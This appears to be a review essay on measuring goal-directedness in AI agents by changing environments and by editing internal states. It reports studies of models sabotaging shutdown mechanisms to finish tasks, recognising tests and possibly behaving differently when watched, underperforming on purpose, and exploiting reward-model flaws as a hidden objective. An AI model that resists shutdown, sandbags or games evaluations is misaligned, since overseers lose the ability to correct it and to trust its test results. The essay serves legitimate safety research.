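In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its capabilities towards a given goal. They compare what a model can do in simpler tasks with what it does in a larger task that requires combining those capabilities.

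Suppose an agent has to find the heavier of two boxes using an unreliable scale. Weighing each box once gives the right answer 70% of the time, and averaging ten weighings of each gives it 95% of the time. If the agent averages ten weighings when the comparison is its whole task, but weighs each box only once when the comparison is part of a larger project, its 70% accuracy in the project doesn't reflect a lack of ability.

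Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four tasks and found that most were not fully goal-directed. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores may not apply to current ones, but it is still useful to compare how a model does on simple tasks with how it does on a task that combines them. The comparison has two weaknesses: a model may score low because it lacks the skill of combining other skills, and a model that deliberately underperformed on the simple tasks would look more goal-directed than it was.

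### Self-preservation or confusion about priorities?

Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, built an environment in which an agent working on a simple task can interfere with a mechanism that would shut it down. Some models did, which could suggest that they wanted to survive. In 2025, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested another explanation, that the instructions were ambiguous, in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* They read the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro and concluded that it was trying to complete what it took to be its main task. When they stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared.

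This result rules out a drive for self-preservation strong enough to override that instruction in this environment, but not a weaker one. An agent that slightly prefers to keep running but cares more about following instructions would behave the same way in both conditions.

Palisade's follow-up, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covered 13 models and more than 100,000 trials. Some models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish their task. How often models resisted depended on the strength, clarity and position of the instruction to allow shutdown. Models were less likely to obey it in the system prompt, where developers normally put standing instructions, than in the user's message.

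A more direct experiment could use Kenton and colleagues' method for separating means from ends. If an agent resists shutdown only to finish its task, it should stop resisting when shutdown no longer affects the task. An experimenter could tell the agent, truthfully, that another system will complete the work if it is shut down. If the agent understood and believed this but still resisted, that would suggest it had some other motive.

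### When the agent recognises the test

*Evaluation awareness* is an agent's ability to tell tests from real use. An agent that behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested can mislead an experimenter. If it recognises every version of an experiment as a test, the experimenter can still learn what affects its behaviour in tests, but the results may not apply to real use.

The problem is more serious if the change makes the situation look like a test, because it is then a fat-hand intervention, one that affects more than the intended variable. In the shutdown experiment, for example, a prominent sentence about allowing shutdown might clarify the agent's priorities, but it might also reveal what the experimenters are looking for. Adding an equally prominent sentence about an unrelated priority would partly control for the emphasis, but not for the hint about shutdown.

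Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models could recognise tests. They used 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about every transcript. Their main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did best:

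| Company | Oldest model tested | Newest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76 (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| OpenAI | 0.78 | 0.83 (GPT-5.4) |
| Google | 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.87 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

These scores show what the models can do when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted. The question may also make a model suspicious. An equal increase in suspicion across all transcripts wouldn't affect the AUROC, but the increase might be larger for ambiguous ones. The method also relies on the models answering honestly.

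Counting how often a model mentions being tested avoids asking it a leading question, but misses cases where the model recognises a test without saying so. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite figures from the UK AI Security Institute, published in an Anthropic system card. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, yet the rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), the system card for the next version, Opus 4.7, reports that the model said it was being tested in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment test. These rates are hard to compare because the tests differ, and a low rate doesn't show that a model is unaware of being tested.

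It is also unclear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues cite studies in which altering a model's awareness of tests changed its safety-related behaviour, in different directions for different models. They also cite a study in which adding or removing statements about being tested had little or no effect on open-weight models' answers. *The Evaluation Differential* discusses work by OpenAI and Apollo Research on training models not to scheme. The training reduced covert behaviour but made the models more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement might have come from recognising the tests.

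### Attempts to remove the problem

One remedy is to build tests from real conversations by deleting a model's last reply and having the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues tested whether this removes a bias in how models rate realism. All the models they compared rated transcripts written by Claude models as more realistic than those written by GPT or Gemini models. The identity of the writer explained 11.25% of the variation in ratings of real transcripts, and still explained between 8.4% and 11.3% when up to nine messages at the end of a conversation were replaced. Li and colleagues recommend using real transcripts written by models from the same family as the model under test. Their result concerns how researchers measure recognition, so tests built from real conversations may still be more convincing than artificial ones.

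Another remedy is to detect from a model's activations whether it has recognised a test. To check whether this works, Donnelly and colleagues made recognition observable by training Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and to avoid mentioning tests in its reasoning. They then applied three kinds of detection method to the activations that preceded the symbol, but none of the methods could reliably predict whether it would appear.

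The symbol is a better sign of test awareness in some settings than in others. When a system prompt reminded the model of its habit, it used the symbol for 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but for only 5.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety test. Telling the model that it was being tested raised the HarmBench figure to 94.3%. In a test of misbehaviour by agents, however, the model used the symbol only 0.2% of the time without this statement and 0.4% with it. Because the symbol was almost always missing even when the model had been told about the test, its absence doesn't show that the model was unaware. The failure of the detection methods therefore provides little evidence about agents, which environment-level experiments mostly study.

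An experimenter can also run the original and changed environments under two descriptions, one presenting the work as a test and the other presenting it as real. If the change has the same effect under both, it is less likely that the effect comes from the model recognizing a test. If the effect appears under only one, it depends on how the work is described, which a single comparison would have missed. However, a model may not believe the description, and a statement that something isn't a test may itself look suspicious.

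## What can edits to internal states establish that environment changes cannot, and the reverse?

An environment change shows what an agent does when its surroundings differ, but not which part of the agent is responsible. Moving an object, for example, measures a *total effect*, the combined result of perception, memory and choice. Editing one internal state cuts that state off from its usual causes and measures only its effect on the action.

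Suppose someone moves the cleaning robot's charger from the kitchen to the hall, and the robot still goes to the kitchen. The experimenter can look for the fault by doctoring the camera's picture to show the charger in the hall, or by editing the robot's memory to match. This table shows where the robot would go in each case:

| Fault | Charger moved | Picture doctored | Memory edited |
|---|---|---|---|
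| None | hall | hall | hall |
| The camera doesn't pick up the charger | kitchen | hall | hall |
| The robot sees the charger but doesn't update its memory | kitchen | kitchen | hall |
| The robot's choice of route ignores its memory | kitchen | kitchen | kitchen |

Only the edit distinguishes the last two faults. But the edit would also have no effect if the experimenter had overwritten the wrong activations, or if the robot relied on a second copy of the charger's position. An edit that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that a state doesn't matter. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, edits to GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, changed its actions only when applied to all of the network's layers at once.

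The simulator that Déletang and colleagues describe also lets an analyst change an agent's saved memory, but they did not do this in any of their six studies.

### Two robots that no environment can tell apart

Some differences between agents are invisible to every environment experiment. Let a *history* h be everything an agent has observed and done so far, and let π(a | h) be the probability that it then takes action a. Suppose that two agents have the same π for every possible history. In any environment, the probability of a whole episode is

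P(o₁, a₁, …, o_T, a_T) = Π_t E(o_t | earlier observations and actions) × π(a_t | h_t).

E is the probability of each observation and depends only on the environment, so it is the same for both agents. π is the same by assumption. Each episode is therefore as likely with one agent as with the other, and an experimenter cannot tell them apart using any statistic calculated from the episodes. Choosing each change in response to the agent's last action doesn't help, because we can treat the experimenter as part of the environment.

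The proof assumes that the history contains everything the experimenter can measure. If the experimenter times the agent's decisions, the timing counts as part of the action. If they can replay an episode with the same random seed, the agents must also match for every seed.

Suppose there are two robots in a corridor of five squares, numbered from left to right. At the start, each robot sees which square the charger is on. After that, it sees only its own position.

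- The *target robot* stores the number of the charger's square. It moves right if that number is higher than its own position, moves left if it is lower, and otherwise stays.
- The *table robot* stores a list of five moves, one for each square it might be in. It copies this list from a built-in table, which has a different list for each position of the charger.

If the charger is in square 4, the target robot stores "4" and the table robot stores "right, right, right, stay, left". The two robots make the same move as each other in any given square, even after someone pushes them along the corridor.

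An edit can tell them apart. If the experimenter overwrites the 4 with a 2, the target robot will go to square 2 from anywhere. To get the same result with the table robot, the experimenter has to change three of the five entries in its list. Changing only its move in square 3 from right to left, for example, would make it shuttle between squares 2 and 3.

Replacing the whole memory would not distinguish the robots. If the experimenter gives each one the complete memory it would have had with the charger in square 2, both will go to square 2. Any two agents that respond identically to every history will also behave alike after such a replacement, because each will act as it would have after the history that its new memory comes from. An edit can reveal a difference between them only if it changes just part of the memory or creates a state that no history would produce.

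The difference between the robots doesn't matter in practice while they stay in this corridor. It could matter if engineers retrained them, because a small adjustment might corrupt one entry in the table robot's list and leave the rest intact. It could also matter in a corridor with six squares, where the target robot's rule would still work but the table robot would have no entry for the new square. An experimenter could discover this by building the longer corridor. But nobody can test every history of a complex agent, so knowing how it works inside can help predict what it will do in untested situations.

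### What an edit leaves open

Editing an internal state shows what that state can do, but not whether ordinary situations produce it. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, separates the *information* a state carries, which depends on its causes, from its *use*, which depends on its effects. One of his examples is a pattern of activations in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 language model from Anthropic, that was triggered by text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it. When researchers amplified the pattern, the model talked obsessively about the bridge.

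The first finding, from varying the model's input, is about what information the pattern carries, while the second, from an edit, is about the model's use of it. The obsession doesn't show that the model is inclined to bring up the bridge in ordinary conversations, because the pattern may never be that active in them. Finding out would require running the model in ordinary conversations and recording how active the pattern is.

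Researchers may also give a state the wrong name. Chalmers discusses an experiment in which researchers altered a middle layer of the language model GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The altered model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But when given the words "Rome has a tower called", it didn't name the Eiffel Tower, so it would be an exaggeration to say that the researchers had made the model believe the tower was in Rome. This edit changed the network's weights rather than a momentary state, but it illustrates the same problem.

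Labels can also reflect the researchers' own concepts. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, give the example of a network trained on the board game Othello. Researchers got very different results when they looked for black and white pieces than when they looked for the current player's pieces and the opponent's.

Changing the environment can help check whether an internal state has been labelled correctly. Suppose an edit makes the cleaning robot turn left, towards the hall. The edited state might represent the charger's position, or it might just be a command to turn left. The experimenter can turn the robot around and repeat the edit. The robot will now turn right if the state represents a position in the hall, but left again if it is a command.

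Goals are harder to label than beliefs. To train a probe, researchers need examples whose correct labels they already know. In Othello, they know where the pieces are. Chalmers points out that it isn't obvious how to extend the method to goals without independent information about the system's goals, which are usually what the researchers want to find out. Environment experiments can supply some of this information. For example, an experimenter could first establish which robots follow parcels and which follow lamps, and then train a probe to tell the two groups apart. Any mistakes in that sorting would put wrong labels in the probe's training data.

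### States that the senses cannot produce

Environment changes can produce only internal states that the agent can reach through its senses. This is often an advantage, because such experiments show only behavior that the agent can produce without being edited. But it also makes it hard to change one belief without changing others. For example, moving the charger to the hall also puts an obstacle there, and the robot may react to the obstacle. A precise edit could change only the robot's memory of where the charger is.

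A similar problem arises if a language model recognises every simulated environment as a test, because none of them will then put it into the state it would be in during real use. An edit that suppressed this recognition might produce something close to that state. But researchers would first have to find the right activations, and the detection methods that Donnelly and colleagues tried were unreliable.

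### A different goal or a wrong belief?

An agent that doesn't respond to a changed rule may not care about the outcome, or it may not know the rule has changed. These two explanations are easy to confuse. Suppose a robot mouse on an icy floor plans with a world model. Before each move, it simulates episodes inside the model, called *imagined rollouts*, and picks the direction that leads to cheese more often. It knows the cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time. It uses all its past moves to estimate its chance of not slipping, and 75 of the first 100 went as intended.

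The experimenter now makes the floor so icy that only 25% of moves go as intended. After n more moves, the mouse's estimate will on average be

p̂ = (75 + 0.25n) / (100 + n).

| Moves since the change | Estimated chance of not slipping | Imagined chance of cheese, going right | Imagined chance of cheese, going left | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 50 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.43 | right |
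| 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | either |
| 150 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.54 | left |
| 300 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.60 | left |

Going left is really the better choice on the icier floor, but for about 100 moves the robot mouse behaves just like the clockwork mouse, even though it is trying to get cheese the whole time. If it had made 10,000 moves before the change, it would need about another 10,000 to switch to going left. If its world model were part of a network with fixed weights and couldn't learn from the new slips, it would never switch.

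With the mouse's estimate and its liking for cheese included, the earlier formula for the advantage of going right becomes

(2p̂ − 1)(2q − 1)u,

where q is the chance that the cheese is on the right and u is how much the mouse values cheese. A mouse that likes cheese and thinks it will usually stay on course has positive values for both u and 2p̂ − 1. A mouse that dislikes cheese and thinks it will usually slip has negative values for both. The product has the same sign, so the two mice make the same choices wherever the experimenter puts the cheese, as long as their beliefs about the floor don't change.

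Editing an agent's internal state can separate its beliefs from its goals. If the experimenter overwrites the robot mouse's estimate with 0.25, it will turn left at once. The clockwork mouse has no estimate to overwrite. Reading the robot mouse's imagined rollouts would also help. If they still show it staying on course most of the time, its failure to switch is not evidence that it doesn't want cheese.

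The experimenter can sometimes also tell the mice apart by changing the environment in a way that relies on something the agent already understands. If the robot mouse sees the experimenter put the cheese on the left, it will go left without having to learn anything about the ice, and the clockwork mouse will still go right. To separate the mouse that likes cheese from the one that dislikes it, the experimenter could offer them cheese with no ice in the way.

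*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* provides some evidence about this problem in a language model. GPT-OSS-20B had to reach a goal square in text grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. The team trained a probe to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its activations. About 70% of the squares in the reconstructed maps matched the real grid. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9% would have been right on the reconstructed map. This share ranged from 37.4% in the most maze-like grids to 88.4% in grids with few walls.

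The study concludes that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate map of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The exact share is uncertain, because the probe may have introduced some of the errors in the maps. A wrong move will also sometimes be right on a faulty map by coincidence, especially in grids with few walls, where two directions are often equally good.

### How much does a clean record prove?

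Even if an agent's goal and beliefs seem clear, an experimenter can observe only a sample of its behaviour. Suppose the agent fails at a rate r. The probability that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 0.05:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If an agent passes all of 1,000 tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.3%. An agent that fails at this rate has a one in twenty chance of passing all 1,000 tests, and it would fail about 3,000 times in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

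The tests also have to be independent. Suppose the experimenter writes ten scenarios and makes 100 small variations of each, and the agent fails in either all variations of a scenario or none. The 1,000 tests then provide only as much information as ten, and the bound rises to 26%.

Finally, the bound applies only to situations like those in the tests. If the tests left out a kind of situation that makes up 1% of real use, the agent could fail every time it occurs, and its overall failure rate could be as high as 1.3%. An agent that misbehaves only when it sees a particular password could pass any number of randomly chosen tests.

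The same arithmetic applies to edits, because an experimenter can try an edit in only a sample of situations. In simple cases, someone who understands the mechanism can check every situation. For the target robot, that means all 25 combinations of its position and the charger's. Nobody can do this for a large network, but examining the network might reveal an internal state that the tests never produced. The experimenter could then search for situations that produce it.

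### Is a goal a pattern in behaviour or an internal state?

How much the target robot and the table robot differ depends on what a goal is. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, compares beliefs and desires to centres of gravity. They are real patterns that help us predict what a system will do, not parts that someone could find by opening it up. If two sets of beliefs and desires predicted a system's behaviour equally well, there might be no deeper fact about which was correct.

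Philosophers call this kind of view *interpretationism*. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) and *What Does ChatGPT Want? An Interpretationist Guide* (Goldstein and Lederman, 2025) apply it to language models. One objection is that it might attribute beliefs and desires even to thermometers. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Dennett replies that a system has beliefs and desires only if attributing them explains the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does.

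For an interpretationist, the target robot and the table robot equally want to reach the charger and differ only in their engineering. On this view, environment experiments can in principle provide all the evidence needed to attribute a goal. Edits still help predict what an agent will do in untested situations.

On a *representational* view, a goal is an internal state that stands for an outcome and causes the agent to bring it about. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a similar contrast between philosophers who think a reason is a cause of the action and Dennett, who thinks it is the best explanation that someone can give of the action. If the representational view is right, environment experiments alone can't establish whether both robots have the goal, because robots with different internal states can behave identically.

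Edits don't fully settle the question either. The table robot's list depends on where the charger is and steers the robot there, so the list as a whole meets both of Chalmers's criteria, information and use. Someone who denies that the list represents the charger's position needs a further requirement, such as that a single part of the memory must stand for the position and that the robot must be able to use it for other purposes.

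Chalmers combines elements of both views. He draws on two projects from the 1970s for working out a person's beliefs and desires from scratch, in which the philosopher Donald Davidson wanted to infer them from behaviour and David Lewis from all the physical facts about the person. Chalmers proposes a version for AI that would start from a network's structure, weights, activations, behaviour and history, together with relevant facts about its environment. The long-term aim is a *thought log*, a running list of the system's goals and beliefs. One entry might be the goal of winning a chess game, and another an 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win it. His concept of a goal is broad; it doesn't require a mind and could apply even to a thermostat.

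If researchers count only stored goals, they could overlook real ones. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a study by El-Gaby and colleagues, who found brain activity in mice that tracked their progress through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the mice didn't need to represent the goal explicitly to reach it. A search for a stored goal might therefore find nothing in an animal that reliably reaches its goal.

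Friedman and Duede argue that internal evidence isn't enough even on a representational view. They distinguish believing something from *accepting* it, which means treating it as true for practical purposes. Both states can guide action and fit together with other states, so a probe may not be able to tell them apart. But acceptance depends on what is at stake, while belief depends on the evidence, so an experimenter has to change the stakes and the evidence and see how the system responds. Similarly, an edit that sends a robot to its charger doesn't show whether the charger is an end or only a means. Cutting the link between the charger and whatever it is useful for might show which it is.

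Behaviour can also show researchers which mechanisms to look for. Friedman and Duede describe research on electric fish, which sense objects through distortions in an electric field. Researchers first applied signals that covered the whole fish. They realised only after observing how the fish capture prey that these signals were mainly a form of communication and that prey produce more localised ones. When they applied localised signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

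*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Goldstein and Levinstein, examines both internal representations and dispositions to act. Friedman and Duede report that Goldstein and Levinstein consider the behavioural evidence about language models much more limited than the evidence about humans, but researchers' access to the models' internals perfect. That access is to activations and weights, and researchers still have to work out what these represent. It is easier to gather more behavioural evidence about agents that run in a simulator.

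## Do the two kinds of experiment agree when run on the same agent?

Researchers have applied both kinds of experiment to only a few agents. In two game-playing networks, the results largely agreed, and environment changes helped show what the edits were doing. In a language model and a robot policy, researchers could read relevant information from the activations, but editing it at a single layer did not change behaviour in the expected way.

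### Cheese or corner

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of the maze networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area in the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner.

Mini and colleagues first looked for a pattern from outside. They ran the network in thousands of random mazes and kept 5,239 runs in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some point. Someone who always predicted that the network would reach the cheese would have been right 71.4% of the time. Three distances raised the accuracy to 82.4%:

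- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner
- the number of steps from the fork to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese

The longer each distance was, the less likely the network was to go for the cheese. An agent that only wanted to reach the cheese quickly would count steps and ignore the straight line from the fork, which may run through walls. Mini and colleagues concluded that being visually close to the cheese activates the network's pursuit of it. The statistics support this only weakly, because leaving out the straight-line distance lowers the accuracy by 0.7 points. They were more confident about the effect of the number of steps. In two mazes with the same straight-line distances, the network was far less likely to pursue the cheese when the path was longer.

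The team then examined 128 *channels* about halfway through the network, each a grid of activations that corresponds roughly to the maze. In 11 of them, the activity marked the position of the cheese. The team replaced the activations in these 11 channels with those from another maze and checked whether the network's most likely move at the fork changed. It changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. These channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, though not entirely, through the position of the cheese.

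Raising one of the network's 32,768 activations often sent it towards the corresponding part of the maze. The team scored this by the average probability per step of following the direct path to the chosen square. In 13-by-13 mazes, the score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These are per-step probabilities rather than success rates, so at 0.695 the chance of following a ten-step path without a detour is 0.695¹⁰, or about 3%.

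Putting real cheese on the chosen square attracted the network more strongly than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues inferred that the network has cheese-seeking mechanisms they had not found. Another possible reason is that the edited activations did not closely resemble those that real cheese produces. Either way, the edits alone would not have shown how far they fell short of the effect of real cheese.

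An environment change also helped to interpret another edit, which made the network ignore the cheese. The edit probably stops the network from detecting cheese in a particular place, rather than removing its goal of reaching cheese. With the edit, the network often behaved as it did when the team removed the cheese from the maze. The edit also worked in other mazes only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position. Applying the edit in reverse did not make the network seek cheese more.

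The behavioural results support the claim that both the cheese and the corner attract the network, and they partly predict which one it will go to. The edits show that the network uses an internal signal of the cheese's location. That signal is closer to a belief than to a goal, and none of the edits isolated how much the network values cheese.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) investigated whether a network that plays this game had learned to plan, even though it had no built-in world model.

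The behavioural evidence came from making the agent stand still for the first five steps of a level, which gave it more time to compute. The agent then solved some levels it would otherwise have failed. We would expect this from a planner, but a network that relies on complicated rules of thumb might also benefit from extra time.

Bush and colleagues then trained probes on the activations for each square of the board. The probes predicted whether the agent would later step onto the square or push a box off it, and in which direction. They did far better than probes given only the board. During the enforced pause, their predictions became more accurate, as if the agent were improving a plan. The agent also began to benefit reliably from pauses at about the stage of training when its plans became readable. This is only a correlation, and many abilities improve together during training.

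To test whether the agent uses these plans, the team built levels with a short route and a long route, some for the agent itself and others for a box. Without edits, the agent takes the short route. The team edited its plan to favour the long route and counted the edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level using that route. As a control, the team made random edits of similar strength.

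| Layer edited | Agent's route, plan edited | Agent's route, random edit | Box's route, plan edited | Box's route, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits succeeded about 30% of the time in most conditions, probably because an agent that leaves the short route has only one other way to finish. The 56.2% is less impressive against that baseline. The 200 levels of each type are also rotations and reflections of just 25 designs, so the sample is smaller than it seems. But the effects are large, especially for the agent's own route.

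The two methods agree here. The pauses show that the agent uses extra time productively, and the edits show further that the states that predict its moves also help to control them. After a successful edit, the agent still put the boxes on the targets, so the edit had changed how it pursued its goal without disrupting the goal. To find out exactly what that goal is, an experimenter would still have to separate things that normally happen together in Sokoban, such as filling the last target and finishing the level.

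### An agent attracted to what resembles its goal

*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that has to reach a given state, such as a position in a maze, without any rewards. The paper proves that, under an assumption about how the agent's representations are trained, the agent acts as if it were rewarded for visiting states whose representations resemble that of the goal. As the agent explores without success, the places it has visited lose this resemblance, so it moves on to others.

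Experiments that changed the agent's starting position and experiments that edited its representations both supported the theory's prediction that the agent will sometimes go to a region far from the goal and avoid one close to it. An observer who inferred the goal from where the agent went early in training could therefore get it badly wrong, even though the agent was trying to reach the assigned goal throughout.

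### A language model and a useless key

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combines environment changes, probes and edits. The researchers told GPT-OSS-20B to reach the goal square in as few steps as possible, and ran it ten times on each of 300 text grids. On average, 97.3% of its moves were optimal in 7-by-7 grids, compared with 78.7% in 15-by-15 grids. Walls made a bigger difference than grid size. Every move was optimal in grids without walls, but only 66.6% were in the most maze-like grids.

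The team then reflected, rotated or transposed each grid, or swapped the start with the goal. These changes don't make the task harder, and none had a statistically significant effect on performance. The team concluded that the model responds to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout.

However, this test could miss a simple bias. Suppose the model were better at reaching goals on the right than on the left. If the original grids had goals on both sides equally often, reflecting them would improve its results in half the grids and worsen them in the other half. The test looked for a consistent rise or fall across all pairs of grids, so it would probably find nothing. Comparing the results separately for goals on the left and on the right would expose the bias.

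Adding a key had a clearer effect. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the team removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Seventy-five percent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

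The study suggests that the model associates keys with progress because it has learned about games. Another possible explanation is that the model was applying advice from its instructions where it wasn't needed. Even when there was no door, the instructions described how keys open doors and stressed that the agent must pick up the key before it can open one. An experimenter could test this by deleting the advice, or by leaving it in and renaming the useless object.

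### A map that may not be the model's own

The map that the team decoded from the model's activations placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, even in the largest grids, but showed walls poorly. After the model had reasoned about its move, accuracy in decoding the map fell from about 75% to 60%, while accuracy in decoding its next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. A probe could also decode some longer plans. Before the reasoning, it predicted the next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% by guessing.

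These results show a correlation between the activations and the grid. By itself, the finding that 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the map suggests that most of its mistakes came from false beliefs about the grid. The rest of the results make that less certain:

| Grid size | Moves right on the real grid | Moves right on the decoded map | Share of wrong moves that were right on the map |
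|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

If the map accurately recorded what the model believed, the model's moves should fit the map at least as well as they fit the real grid. At every grid size, they fit the map slightly or considerably worse. The study also reports the reverse of the 57.9% figure. Of the moves that were wrong on the map, 86.6% were right on the real grid in 7-by-7 grids and 61.1% in 15-by-15 grids.

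Combined, these figures imply that in 7-by-7 grids, about 1.3% of all moves were right only on the map and about 8.6% were right only on the real grid. In 15-by-15 grids, the shares were about 12.8% and 13.1%. Many of the errors in the maps must therefore have come from the probe, not the model.

The team notes that the maps are blurred, so choosing a single square for the agent and another for the goal loses information. When they allowed several candidate squares for each, the maps accounted for more of the moves than the real grid did. But each extra candidate gives a move another chance to count as right, so even an uninformative map would have accounted for more moves. A fairer comparison would use the same number of candidates placed at random near the true positions.

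### Readable but hard to edit

The team edited the model's activations to test whether the information in the map affects its choice of move. They used pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal. The two grids in each pair had different best moves, and the model chose correctly in both. The team then copied activations from one grid's run into the other's and checked whether the chosen move changed.

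Copying the activations of a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts, which covered three layers and several places in the text, including those where the probes had found the map. Copying all layers at once did change the move, but only when done in the text of the grid or immediately before the model's answer. In 144 control cases where both grids required the same move, copying did not change it.

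The successful edits reveal little about the map. Replacing every layer's activations for the text of the grid is almost the same as giving the model a different grid, so we learn little more from it than from moving the goal. Replacing activations just before the answer may only copy a decision the model has already made. The failed edits don't show that the model ignores the map, because it may store the same information in many layers. The study leaves the causal role of the map unresolved.

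*STAGE* (2026) reports a similar result from a preliminary test of OpenVLA, a robot policy, using 100 pairs of instructions that named different target objects. The researchers copied one layer's activations from the run with the new target into the run with the original one. This moved the robot's action closer to the one for the new target in only 37% of cases, and the average distance between the two actions rose slightly, from 1.29 to 1.34. *STAGE* interprets this as readable information that transfers only weakly to actions, and warns against concluding that the robot ignores that information.

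An older study suggests one reason small edits can fail. *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) examined VPT, a network that plays Minecraft. When a tree is straight ahead, VPT often gives chopping it a probability above 99.99%. Removing the output of a single attention head, one of the units that retrieve information from earlier frames, affected VPT's actions only when it was uncertain. The edits to GPT-OSS-20B might likewise have had more effect on moves where the model was nearly undecided.

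An environment change revealed VPT's most worrying behaviour. Jucys and colleagues placed a villager in brown clothes under some leaves and stopped it from walking away. VPT punched the villager to death in about 30% of episodes. Jucys and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, but they also think VPT mistook the villager for a tree trunk. If so, VPT was pursuing its usual goal but misperceived the villager, which makes this another case where a wrong belief looks like a wrong goal.

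The same study shows how misleading a few episodes can be. The team gave VPT a pickaxe and put it in front of a tree and a block of diamond ore, which was worth 20 times as much reward. It chose the tree in one episode and the diamond in the next. In another experiment, they gave it enough wood at the start to make a crafting table. VPT dropped the wood and went to find trees. This happened on the first attempt, but the team needed more than 500 further episodes to see it again.

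### Searching for a hidden objective

In all these studies, the researchers were looking for a particular goal or plan. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested whether people could discover an objective they did not know about. The researchers first taught a language model about flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model also exploited flaws its training never rewarded. This suggests that it had learned a general objective of pleasing reward models and not just a collection of habits.

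Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. Three identified the objective, using methods that included studying the model's activations, trying unusual prompts and searching its training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, failed.

The audit shows that prompting alone was not enough for the fourth team to find the objective in the time available. It doesn't show that internal methods work better than behavioural ones, because that team lacked the training data as well as the weights, and training data can reveal an objective without anyone looking at an activation. A fair comparison would need one team with the weights but no training data, and another with the data but no weights.

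Behavioural methods did better in a later benchmark, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). It contains 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. The models do not admit to the behaviour when asked. An AI investigator tried to uncover it with different sets of tools. The most effective tools used other language models to write a wide variety of prompts, which amounts to changing the environment many times.

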